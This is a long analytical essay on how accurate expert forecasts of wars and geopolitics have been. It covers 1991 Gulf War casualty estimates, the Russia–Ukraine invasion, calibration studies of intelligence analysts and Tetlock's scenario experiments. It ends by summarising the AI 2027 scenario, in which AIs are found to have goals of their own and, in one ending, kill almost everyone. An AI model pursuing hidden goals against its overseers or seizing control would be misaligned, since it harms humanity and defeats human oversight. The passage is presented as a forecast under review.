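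In *Estimating casualties in a war to overthrow Saddam* (Brookings, 2003), O'Hanlon fairly defended the independent analysts. Nearly all their casualty estimates were too high, but they correctly expected a short, decisive war that would kill far fewer Americans than Korea or Vietnam. Their forecasts were accurate enough to help a senator who wanted to know whether this would be another Vietnam.

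### Forecasts, precautions and advocacy

Some of the casualty estimates were never meant as the most likely outcome. Medical planners sensibly aim high, because preparing for 20,000 casualties and getting 615 wastes some hospital beds, while preparing for too few leaves wounded soldiers without care. It is a mistake to use such a precaution as a forecast, as Senator Edward Kennedy did when he cited the 45,000 body bags sent to the Gulf as evidence of the coming loss of life. Anderson argues that the high estimates also had a military drawback, because they led planners to put medical supplies ahead of combat power.

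The strategist Edward Luttwak told the Senate that thousands would die in a ground invasion, but admitted after the war that he had never given his real forecast. He had wanted the military to rely on air power, and he explained that an advocate offers forecasts only when they help the cause. Few experts admit this, and an evaluator can rarely tell which other forecasts were also made to help a cause.

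Besides casualties, the Los Angeles Times' *Doomsday for War Forecasts* (1991) listed other fears that did not come true: Iraq would use chemical weapons, terrorists would strike around the world, Israel would join the war, the coalition would fall apart, and oil would pass $60 a barrel. Hardly any of the experts it quoted had given a probability. If ten disasters each had an independent 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all ten was 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. It was reasonable to warn of these dangers, but many people had said that they would happen.

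### Numbers, morale and skill

Dupuy's team assumed that 480,000 Iraqi soldiers would be defending Kuwait, a figure from published reports. According to a later US Air Force survey, 336,000 were in and near Kuwait in January 1991, because units were short of men and many soldiers were on leave. During the bombing, 25 to 30 per cent of them deserted and about 10 per cent became casualties, which left 200,000 to 220,000 to face the ground attack.

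Errors like this multiply. Suppose that American losses are proportional to the number of Iraqi soldiers multiplied by the days of ground fighting. Posen's 20 days against 480,000 soldiers come to 9.6 million soldier-days. The actual war lasted four days against about 210,000 soldiers, which comes to 0.84 million, or just under 9 per cent of Posen's figure. The same percentage of his range of 4,000 to 10,000 casualties is 350 to 875, and the actual figure was 615. The calculation is crude, partly because the Iraqi collapse itself shortened the ground war. But the total could have been ten times too high even if the historical casualty rates were about right.

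Epstein defended his model by saying that the Iraqis hadn't resisted, and that "if war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply". This is a weak argument, because whether the Iraqis would resist was a large part of what people wanted to know. If a forecaster can decide afterwards that a war didn't count as a war, no result can prove the forecast wrong.

Experts still disagree about how much morale mattered. The political scientist John Mueller complained in *The Perfect Enemy* that well-known accounts of the victory scarcely mention Iraqi morale. (In January 1991 Mueller had himself warned that the Iraqis might fight house to house in Kuwait City.) The defence analyst Stephen Biddle put more weight on skill. He argued that American losses were so low because a large gap in skill combined with new technology, and defended this view in the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory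 Misunderstood"* (1997). Some of Iraq's best units, the Republican Guard, did fight back, but they made serious mistakes that American weapons could exploit almost as well as on a test range. Biddle thinks coalition losses would have reached or exceeded the pre-war estimates without those mistakes.

If Biddle is right, better weapons and better training are each worth much more when combined, so a model that gives a separate bonus for each will fail in this kind of war. The Republican Guard's resistance is also evidence against Epstein's claim that there was no real war to model.

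Dupuy ran his model again in March 1991 with corrected assumptions and got 70 killed and 417 wounded in the ground war, very close to the actual figures. But he already knew those figures when he chose the new assumptions, and he didn't publish the details, so the result is much weaker evidence for the model than a correct forecast in December would have been.

### Would Russia invade?

In the winter of 2021–22, American intelligence anticipated Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than it had the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. The historian Hew Strachan writes in a foreword reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation* (2024) that Western agencies detected signs of a possible attack from late 2021. They published their conclusions, partly to deter Russia. Many people in Kyiv and most outside experts still struggled to believe that Russia would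 invade.

Jonas Driedger and Mikhail Polianskii, who had also thought a full-scale invasion unlikely, surveyed the experts' arguments in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (2023). They found that most had weighed what Russia stood to gain and lose by invading. These experts expected Russia to face heavy fighting, a hostile population, sanctions and isolation, which would threaten President Vladimir Putin's hold on power. They thought Putin could see this too and so would not invade. In December 2021 Frederick Kagan and colleagues at the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, set out the risks to Putin and forecast that he was "very unlikely to launch an invasion".

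The experts were right that the costs would be enormous, and Driedger and Polianskii find that the Russian government had plenty of information indicating this. They argue that it invaded anyway mainly because it had become more willing to take risks and was wrongly certain about how the war would go.

Some invented numbers can illustrate the difference between these reasons. Suppose that, after counting all losses, a leader values leaving Ukraine alone at 40 points, a successful invasion at 100 and a failed one at 0. Outside experts put the chance of success at 30 per cent. Invading is then worth 30 points on average, which is less than 40, so they predict peace. A leader with *misplaced certainty* accepts those values but believes the chance of success is 90 per cent, and so expects 90 points from invading and attacks. A leader with high *risk acceptance* may agree with the experts about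 the 30 per cent but care disproportionately about a great success. If that leader values each outcome at the square of its points, leaving Ukraine alone is worth 1,600 and invading is worth 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000 on average, so this leader also attacks.

Misplaced certainty and a greater acceptance of risk could each have led to the invasion, so the invasion alone does not show which explanation is correct. Russia's handling of its foreign reserves is better evidence. The government left a large part of them in Western institutions, which froze them after the invasion. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that no one could have predicted such sanctions. A leader who expected them and accepted the risk would presumably have moved more of the money first. This suggests that misplaced certainty, at least about sanctions, played a large part. The evidence for growing risk acceptance comes from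 Russia's operations since the mid-2000s, but it includes the 2022 invasion, so it is less useful for explaining that invasion. Driedger and Polianskii also allow that control of Ukraine may have been worth more to the Kremlin than outsiders thought.

The experts' mistake was a form of mirror-imaging. They assumed that Putin saw the same drawbacks to war as they did and gave them similar weight, though they did not think he shared their politics. American intelligence analysts had reasoned in much the same way about Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

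Some experts qualified their forecasts more carefully than others. Henry Hale, a specialist in Russian public opinion, argued that a war would hurt Putin at home, but made his forecast depend on whether Putin understood this. The economist Sergei Guriev noted that the Kremlin might see benefits that outsiders didn't know about. Driedger and Polianskii conclude that the more successful forecasters stated their assumptions and considered several causes. Their conclusion is plausible, but they didn't draw a systematic sample, and they call for a larger survey to test how and why the predictions differed.

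### How the war would go

American intelligence was wrong about what would happen next. Two weeks before the invasion, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Instead, the Russians retreated from Kyiv after about five weeks. At a hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King said that officials had explicitly told senators that Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency replied that the agencies had done a great job of predicting what the Russians would do.

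Someone who thought Russia would win in three days had less reason to doubt that it would attack. Overrating the Russian army may even have made the invasion plan easier to believe, since the Kremlin overrated the army too. The experts who doubted that Russia would invade did so mainly because of the sanctions and long occupation that would follow. Driedger and Polianskii found that these experts did not expect Ukraine to stop the advance on Kyiv either.

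Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, examined what outside experts had published about the two armies. They collected 181 reports, articles and broadcasts from think tanks and the media, from February 2015 to April 2022, and held three workshops. They found a "remarkable degree of consensus" that Russia would defeat Ukraine's regular forces quickly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Washington think tank that published their study, had itself published a prediction in November 2021 that Russian forces would probably overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours".

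Cohen and O'Brien say that analysts concentrated on equipment, doctrine and reforms, and neglected corruption, logistics and the will to fight. They also say that analysts treated similar evidence differently for the two sides:

- Analysts often mentioned corruption as a Ukrainian weakness but rarely discussed its effect on the Russian army.
- They gave Russian troops credit for experience in Syria, where Russia had used few ground forces. They gave Ukrainian troops little credit for eight years of fighting against Russian forces and their proxies in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine.
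- They took Russia's large, carefully choreographed exercises as proof of ability, but dismissed the Ukrainian army's confidence in itself.

Analysts even compared troop numbers poorly. Russia had 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, a ratio of more than four to one. But Russia's force near the border had at most about 175,000 to 200,000 men, and Ukraine's army alone had about 150,000. Many officers use a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Strachan thinks the rule is misleading, but Russia's force fell far short of it anyway. Analysts could have noticed this from the numbers alone, without knowing anything about morale.

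Mirror-imaging affected this forecast as well. Analysts expected Russia to open with "shock and awe", an American term for an overwhelming air attack like the one the United States used against Iraq in 2003. *The Economist* suggested that Russia might reach Kyiv as easily as the Americans had reached Baghdad. Many expected a guerrilla war against the occupiers to follow, as it had in Iraq. But Russia's air force could not coordinate attacks on that scale, and Ukraine's army was much better prepared than Saddam Hussein's had been.

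Cohen and O'Brien blame the mistaken predictions on the structure of the profession. Between 10 and 20 analysts dominated the discussion, and they cited and approved of one another's work. Nearly all studied Russia, and hardly any specialised in Ukraine. Some of the most optimistic judgments about Ukraine came from soldiers who had trained its army. But British officials filed reports from British trainers under "defence engagement" and did not use them to assess how well Ukraine would fight.

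### Objections to Cohen and O'Brien

The political scientist Bettina Renz had already answered earlier versions of these criticisms in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023). She argues that politicians and pundits exaggerated Russian strength after the seizure of Crimea in 2014, while many specialists tried to correct them. In 2016, for example, the Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll warned that overestimating the Russian military had become the greater danger. Specialists had written about its corruption, poor morale and weak command since the 1990s. Renz denies that they agreed Russia would win quickly, and says most did not try to predict the war's outcome.

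The dispute is partly about who counts as an expert. Renz includes only people who know the region and the language and have a record of research on the Russian military, and excludes journalists who write about it occasionally. Cohen and O'Brien include newspapers and magazines, though they say the consensus was strongest among recognised specialists. Neither side drew a random sample. Renz belongs to the group being criticised and picks out the warnings its members gave, while Cohen and O'Brien quote the group's most confident mistakes.

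The list of 181 items has other weaknesses. Three London institutes supplied 60 of them. Some of the 181 date from after the invasion, so they cannot be forecasts of how it would begin. Cohen and O'Brien do not say how many predicted a quick Russian victory, so readers have to trust their description of the consensus. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) reports a further complaint, that Cohen and O'Brien wanted to discredit critics of full support for Ukraine. Even if they did, the quotations are real, and several are very hard to defend.

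Renz argues more broadly that chance and the enemy's choices make any war unpredictable. A good estimate can therefore score badly. An analyst who gave Kyiv an 80 per cent chance of falling within a month would have a poor Brier score of 0.64 on that question, but the estimate could still have been sound, because events with an 80 per cent probability should fail to happen one time in five. Collecting 181 documents doesn't solve this problem, because they all concern one war and many of their authors relied on each other.

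But an estimate can be flawed whatever the outcome. Before the invasion, anyone could have compared the number of Russian troops near the border with the size of the Ukrainian army, or asked why analysts counted Syria as useful experience but not the Donbas. These are Cohen and O'Brien's best criticisms, because they would still be valid if Kyiv had fallen. Another is that analysts did not state their uncertainty. An analyst who thinks war is unpredictable should not write that this one could be over in a day or so.

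Others defend the estimate of the Russian army by blaming the Russian plan. A contributor to the website War on the Rocks pointed out that the plan ignored Russia's own doctrine and exercises, and that the invasion had no overall commander. This would have been hard to foresee. Cohen and O'Brien reply that there is no evidence that the Russian general staff objected to attacking in several directions at once, and that poor logistics and badly protected columns would have hurt any plan. Later events give them some support, because Russia still advanced slowly when it concentrated its forces in the Donbas from April 2022. The plan probably made the opening failure much worse, but it does not fully explain the error in the estimate.

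A similar defence is that Russia nearly succeeded. On the first day, its airborne troops attacked Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, and Ukrainian guardsmen and regular troops delayed them long enough to prevent a quick dash into the city. Cohen and O'Brien doubt that such a dash would have worked, because Kyiv was full of armed defenders. Mariupol, a much smaller city, held out for nearly three months. Cohen and O'Brien are right to be suspicious of near misses, because forecasters who were wrong can almost always find one. Still, the first days could have gone differently, and it was not absurd to give Russia a substantial chance of taking Kyiv.

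The National Interest's reviewer, Peter Rutland, adds that Russia still held 18 per cent of Ukraine in October 2024, and that future historians would call this a victory if the war ended then. Russia's gains matter for judging the war, but the forecast that Kyiv would fall within days or weeks was still wrong.

The error may have affected military aid to Ukraine. In January 2022 two RAND analysts argued in *Foreign Policy* that Western weapons would make no difference to Ukraine because Russia would win too quickly. Cohen and O'Brien believe such pessimism made Western governments slower to send arms. If so, the forecast made a quick Russian victory slightly more likely. Renz considers their claim difficult to verify, and Rutland notes that governments also feared Russia would capture the weapons.

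Experts do not seem to have become much more modest. In January 2023 *Foreign Affairs* asked 73 of them whether Ukraine would eventually have to give up territory. Their answers varied widely, but 44 rated their confidence at seven out of ten or higher.

### Overrating the stronger-looking army

In 2022, experts overrated the army that looked stronger on paper. The forecasts of 1991 are evidence that they don't usually do this, since the coalition was clearly stronger and did far better than expected. The two wars in between, over Kosovo and Iraq, make it even harder to generalize.

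| War | Stronger on paper | Common expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf, 1991 | American-led coalition | Thousands of Americans killed | 148 killed in action |
| Kosovo, 1999 | NATO | Serbia gives in within days | 78 days of bombing |
| Iraq, 2003 | American-led coalition | Quick invasion, fairly short stay | Baghdad fell in three weeks, then years of insurgency |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Russia | Kyiv falls within days | Russia left the Kyiv area after about five weeks |

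In March 1999 NATO began bombing Serbia to stop its attacks on Albanians in Kosovo. Many Western officials expected the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to give in after a few days, and the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said on the first evening that she did not expect a long operation. Milošević did not give in until June. NATO lost nobody in combat, so the officials had overestimated how quickly bombing would change his mind rather than what NATO's aircraft could do.

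Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, analysts remembered their mistaken predictions of 1991. Brookings' *Counting Casualties* called such predictions "notoriously inaccurate", and O'Hanlon found his colleagues warier of making them. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that the war might last six days or six weeks, and doubted that it would last six months. He was right about the fight against the Iraqi army, but American troops stayed until 2011 and about 4,500 of them died. The optimists had mostly ignored the problem of governing Iraq, which officials had discussed at the Desert Crossing war game four years earlier.

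Western analysts have both overrated and underrated their countries' enemies. They overrated Iraq's army in 1991 and Russia's in 2022, but underrated Serbia's endurance in 1999 and Iraqi resistance after the invasion of 2003. In older cases, observers did not always overrate the side that looked stronger. Cohen and O'Brien found that before Japan's war with Russia in 1904–05, leading newspapers considered the two navies about equal, or even considered Japan's better.

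A narrower pattern fits 1991 and 2022 better, in which analysts admired an army for having fought recently without asking what it had learned. They called the Iraqis battle-hardened after eight years of war with Iran, but that war had not prepared them for a fast-moving opponent with control of the air. Russian pilots had flown thousands of missions over Syria, but against enemies with hardly any air defences.

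The optimism of 1999 and 2003 probably has a different cause, because it came largely from governments that were about to start a war and wanted support for it. Putin made the same kind of mistake in 2022. Rutland cites the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's finding that countries that started wars since 1945 have lost 80 per cent of the time. Forecasters could have used this baseline to check the confidence of early 2022, though it is rough because it depends on who is judged to have started each war and what counts as losing. For example, the 1991 war fits the rule if Iraq started it by invading Kuwait, but not if the coalition started it with the bombing.

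Part of this record may come from how wars begin. If governments sometimes overrate their own armies and sometimes underrate them, the ones that overrate them will attack more often. Attackers will then tend to have been too optimistic, even if governments as a whole are not.

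## Measured probability judgments and experiments with scenarios

Few of the experts who misjudged Iraq in 1991 or Russia in 2022 gave probabilities, so nobody can measure how overconfident they were. Sherman Kent's office had the same problem with its validity studies in the 1950s. Some researchers have since collected numerical probabilities from people who did not yet know the answers. In two of the largest collections from people who work in national security, Canadian intelligence analysts were not confident enough, while officials from NATO countries and their partners were far too confident.

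### Canadian intelligence forecasts

From March 2005 to December 2011, fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat gave their forecasts numerical probabilities on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10. In one forecast, they judged it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months. The numbers appeared only in internal drafts, so officials who received the finished reports saw just the words.

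*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared these numbers with what happened. Of the 1,943 forecasts that had a number, about a fifth were too imprecise to judge clearly whether they had come true. After a few other exclusions, 1,514 remained. Two specialists from outside the division judged the outcomes and agreed on 90 per cent of a sample that both judged.

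The analysts did very well. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who gave the events' overall frequency as the probability every time would have scored 0.240. Leaving out the vague forecasts did not distort the result much. The score rose to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes gave the ambiguous outcomes partial marks, and to 0.097 when they instead added the forecasts that said only "could" or "might" and treated each as a 50 per cent forecast.

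The main flaw in the forecasts was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that they could improve calibration by moving the probabilities away from 50 per cent, so that 75 per cent became 90 and 90 per cent became 100. This reduced the average distance from perfect calibration from about 13 percentage points to less than 5. They fitted the correction to the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably work less well on new ones. It would also be risky to use when advising a minister, because it turns a 90 per cent forecast into a certainty.

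In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts that used words such as "likely". They could translate only 2,013 into numbers, and these were again accurate but underconfident. Policymakers may not have benefited fully from this accuracy, however. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) found that accuracy fell substantially if readers relied on their own idea of what the words meant.

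### A survey of 1,894 officials

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 students at four colleges for military officers and security officials: the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. About three quarters were serving officers and the rest civilians. They made 63,130 judgments between 2015 and 2023. Over 90 per cent of the students took part at most sessions, an unusually high rate for a survey of officials.

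Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned current facts, for example whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. About 2,500 of the judgments were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman compared them with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and with members of the public who took one of the same surveys through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website.

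| Stated probability | True: officials | True: Good Judgment Project | True: Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering "50 per cent" throughout. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but they lost the benefit of this knowledge by being too sure. Only 57 per cent of the statements they put at 90 per cent were true, so their average score on these works out at 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.35. If they had said 57 per cent, it would have been just under 0.25.

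The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent at most. Across 280 such questions, the sum averaged 110 per cent and was above 100 for 244 of them. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. This might help explain why analysts exaggerate threats and expect too much change.

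### Why the results differ

Friedman's officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their answers about facts, so his use of factual questions does not explain the difference between them and the Canadians, who were forecasting. The use of numbers does not explain it either. In some sessions Friedman had officials answer in words, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68 per cent of the time.

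The choice of questions probably matters more. The Canadian analysts wrote about countries they studied for a living, and an analyst who had no idea whether a ceasefire would hold could write about something else. An artillery colonel taking Friedman's survey had to answer questions about Boko Haram, Venezuelan refugees and Saudi oil exports. Mandel also wrote in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that "it is difficult to be overconfident when you are correct most of the time." Analysts who are right 94 per cent of the time are overconfident on average only if their stated confidence averages more than 94 per cent.

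Mandel and Barnes tested whether the analysts had chosen easy topics, and found no support for this. The forecasts highlighted as key judgments were as accurate as the rest. Forecasts close to 0 or 100 per cent, which should have been the easy ones, were worse at separating what happened from what did not. This is good evidence that the analysts did not pad their reports with obvious claims, but it can't show how they would have done on questions someone else had picked.

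Review before publication may also have made the analysts underconfident. Managers checked each Canadian forecast, and analysts usually consulted other experts and officials while drafting. The analysts knew they would have to defend their judgments to sceptical readers. They were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, which suggests they were being deliberately cautious. Friedman thinks that most officials may be instinctively overconfident, and that their organisations may overcorrect for this.

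American evidence complicates this explanation. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates. Many agencies review these estimates, yet the early judgments were quite overconfident. Later ones were better. So review doesn't reliably make analysts cautious. Friedman and Zeckhauser had warned in 2014 that it could make estimates either more or less accurate.

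A second American study, by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, found that 99 forecasts from intelligence reports were poorly calibrated overall. The reports did not state probabilities on these questions, so other analysts read them and inferred the probabilities. According to *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a published commentary on the study, the inferred probabilities closely followed those analysts' personal opinions. The study may therefore have measured the accuracy of the analysts' opinions as much as that of the reports.

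Feedback is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Most officials never learn how well calibrated they are, which must make overconfidence harder to correct. But the Canadian analysts do not seem to have had much feedback either, since Mandel and Barnes describe caution as a sensible norm for an intelligence service that lacks systematic feedback. The analysts' managers presumably told them when an important forecast failed, but they did not get regular scores.

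Training helps, at least briefly. Friedman gave a randomly chosen group of 689 officials a short text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph of those participants' results. The officials spent an average of two minutes on it, and their Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not see it. Almost all of the gain came from less extreme answers. This is impressive for two minutes' work, but the trained group still did worse than someone answering "50 per cent" to everything. Each person took only one survey, so Friedman could not test whether the effect lasted.

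The two studies lead to opposite advice. Friedman recommends treating a likely outcome as closer to 60 per cent than to 90. That adjustment would have removed most of the skill from the Canadian analysts' forecasts. Mandel and Barnes's correction would have made the officials' bad answers much worse. Anyone who receives a 90 per cent forecast therefore needs to know the forecasters' record. If they have none, it is safer to assume they are overconfident, especially if they answered quickly on a subject outside their field.

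### Tetlock's experiments with scenarios

Consultants sell scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence. They ask clients to imagine several futures in detail and so stop assuming that one of them will happen. Philip Tetlock, who later criticised *Global Trends*, tried such exercises on political experts and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* is mainly about a forecasting study that ran for almost twenty years. According to Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience. Most questions offered three possible outcomes. The experts barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and they did worse than someone simply predicting that the recent past would continue. They clearly beat a group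 of undergraduates.

Tetlock sorted the experts by how they thought. *Hedgehogs* apply one big idea to everything, while *foxes* combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes were better forecasters, but an exercise in imagining alternatives harmed their forecasts the most.

Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for this simple question added up to about 1, as they should. He then divided the possible futures into many more detailed ones, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of bitterness between the two sides, and asked for a probability for each. The totals now averaged 1.58 across the experts and 2.09 among the foxes. Bryan Caplan, writing about the book for Econlib (2006), adds that foxes who specialised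 in the subject were the worst affected.

Tetlock's explanation is that a vague possibility such as "Canada breaks up" turns into a series of vivid stories. Quebec leaves, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. Each story seems plausible while the expert is thinking about it, and all the others become hard to keep in mind. Experts who know a country well can presumably add detail to such stories most easily. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss the odd stories.

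The experts later adjusted their numbers to add up to 100 per cent, but the adjusted numbers were still distorted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert starts with a 70 per cent chance that Canada stays together and a 30 per cent chance that it breaks up. The expert then considers five ways it could break up and gives them probabilities that total 88 per cent, which raises the overall sum to 158 per cent. Dividing everything by 1.58 brings the total back to 100 per cent, but the chance of a break-up is now 56 per cent, almost double the original figure, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. In Tetlock's experiment, the foxes' accuracy after the adjustment fell to the hedgehogs' level.

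The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the probability totals. Tetlock used two subjects, Canada and the Japanese economy, and the exercises raised the experts' probabilities for events that did not happen. If Quebec had left Canada, the same inflated probabilities would have looked accurate. But the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to 209 per cent, whatever happens in Quebec. Friedman's paired questions showed a smaller version of the same error in a much larger group of officials, who had only a single sentence to consider.

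### More detail, less probability

Tetlock's experts overrated a whole set of stories. People can also overrate a single story because it contains more detail, an error known as the *conjunction effect*. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The last term is at most 1, so A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone. Each added detail lowers the probability of a story or leaves it the same. But a detail can supply a cause or motive, which makes the story easier to believe.

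Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of participants at an international forecasting conference for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although both groups' were below 1 per cent. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break in relations that the first group had not thought of or had not taken seriously.

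A scenario of future war may contain dozens of such details. If a scenario makes ten independent claims, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, the expected number of true claims is eight. The chance that all ten are true is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, and the chance that at least two are false is about 62 per cent. An author could therefore get every probability right and still write a scenario that will probably not happen as told.

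If the author is as overconfident as Friedman's officials, each claim marked 80 per cent has only a 55 per cent chance of being true. On average, 5.5 of the ten claims will then be true, and the chance that all ten are true is 0.55^10, or about one in 400.

Claims in a real scenario are seldom independent, because earlier events usually help to cause later ones. In the extreme case, if all ten claims depend on a single assumption that has an 80 per cent chance of being right, there is an 80 per cent chance that all ten are true and a 20 per cent chance that none is. The expected number of true claims is still 8. A reviewer who found that all ten had come true should treat this as little more evidence than one correct assumption. The same caution applies to any probability an author attaches to an AI scenario as a whole.

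### Can scenarios still widen thinking?

Defenders of scenarios can reply that Tetlock tested scenarios on the wrong problem. His experts had already given Canada's breakup a probability before the exercise began. Even an exaggerated probability may be more useful than none when forecasters have left out an event altogether, as RAND's economists left out the Soviet collapse.

This is a reasonable argument, but a scenario exercise, like a wargame, could help people find possibilities and still make them worse at judging how likely those are. Collins also concludes that Tetlock's exercise confused the foxes and did not make the hedgehogs, who most needed help, more open-minded.

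The Good Judgment Project provides the closest thing to experimental support. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training and teamwork. Collins describes in *Better forecasting* one course that taught people to develop scenarios by questioning their assumptions, identifying the forces behind events and considering the best and worst cases. Friedman reports that a one-hour online course in reducing cognitive biases made the project's forecasters significantly more accurate. This supports training in general but does not cleanly test whether imagining futures helps. Even the scenario course taught forecasters that the probabilities of their options must add up to 100 per cent, which guards against the error that Tetlock found.

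Friedman also recommends considering several possibilities at once. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, but the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Friedman argues that analysts who ask only whether Iraq is building a bomb are likely to find evidence that it is, and that they should instead divide 100 per cent probability among centrifuges, rockets and other uses. Friedman did not test this method, and Tetlock's results are a reason to use it carefully. An analyst who listed six kinds of centrifuge programme and one kind of rocket would probably end up more convinced that the tubes were for centrifuges. The method should be safer with a few rival explanations described in similar detail.

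### From one year to twenty years

The Canadian forecasts looked ahead about a year at most. Those that looked more than six months ahead were no less accurate, but this is a very short range from which to draw conclusions about forecasts for twenty years ahead. Within a year, most governments, armies and alliances change little, and analysts can use what they know about the people in charge, few of whom will still be in office twenty years later.

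*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the rare evidence on longer horizons. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely it was that various countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and that various borders would change over 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022 he could score their forecasts. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster as the forecast horizon lengthened on subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage.

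Tetlock and colleagues chose questions to give forecasters a "sporting chance". Nuclear status and borders change slowly, and somebody in 1988 could already see that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to become a nuclear power. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time. A single event could also change the result. The experts' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had obtained the bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war. These results are encouraging for forecasts about slow changes, but weak support for a twenty-year scenario about new weapons, a new rival and a war.

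A one-year test also can't show whether forecasters account for the way risk accumulates over longer periods. An event with an independent 20 per cent chance of happening in each five-year period has a 59 per cent chance of happening within twenty years, but many people give nearly the same probability for five years as for twenty. An analyst who says 20 per cent for five years and 25 per cent for twenty could be well calibrated on the shorter question and far too low on the longer one.

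Overconfidence seems more likely to carry over to twenty-year claims than the Canadian analysts' accuracy. Friedman's officials were more overconfident about the future than about the present, and people who write long-range scenarios get almost no feedback before they retire. These writers have months to think, while Friedman's officials had a few minutes for a whole survey. But Tetlock's foxes became less accurate after thinking through more possibilities, so time spent adding detail to a scenario may make its writer more confident without improving the forecast.

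## How AI scenarios have fared so far

The best-known AI scenarios cover only a few years, unlike scenarios set twenty years ahead, so their authors and other reviewers have already checked parts of them.

### What *AI 2027* described

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes how AI might develop from mid-2025 to about 2030, with many dates and numbers. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the year before, and had founded the AI Futures Project to write it.

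In the scenario, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) get steadily better at writing code during 2025 and 2026 and begin to speed up AI research. In early 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has nearly automated coding, and China steals its best model. AI then improves itself so quickly that within about a year it is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the AIs have goals of their own, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the committee decides to keep racing, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the other it decides to slow down a little, and with luck people avoid that outcome.

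The authors wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", but they did not expect everything to happen on time. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the rapid phase, but their medians (the dates they thought equally likely to prove too early or too late) were later. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning that progress would be slower about four times in five. The post adds that changing the date would have been "annoying".

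Another co-author, Eli Lifland, explained how the team chose events in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. For the main points, such as government involvement, the team chose what it thought most likely. It then filled in details that it thought individually unlikely, such as the particular goals of the scenario's AIs, which it gave a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

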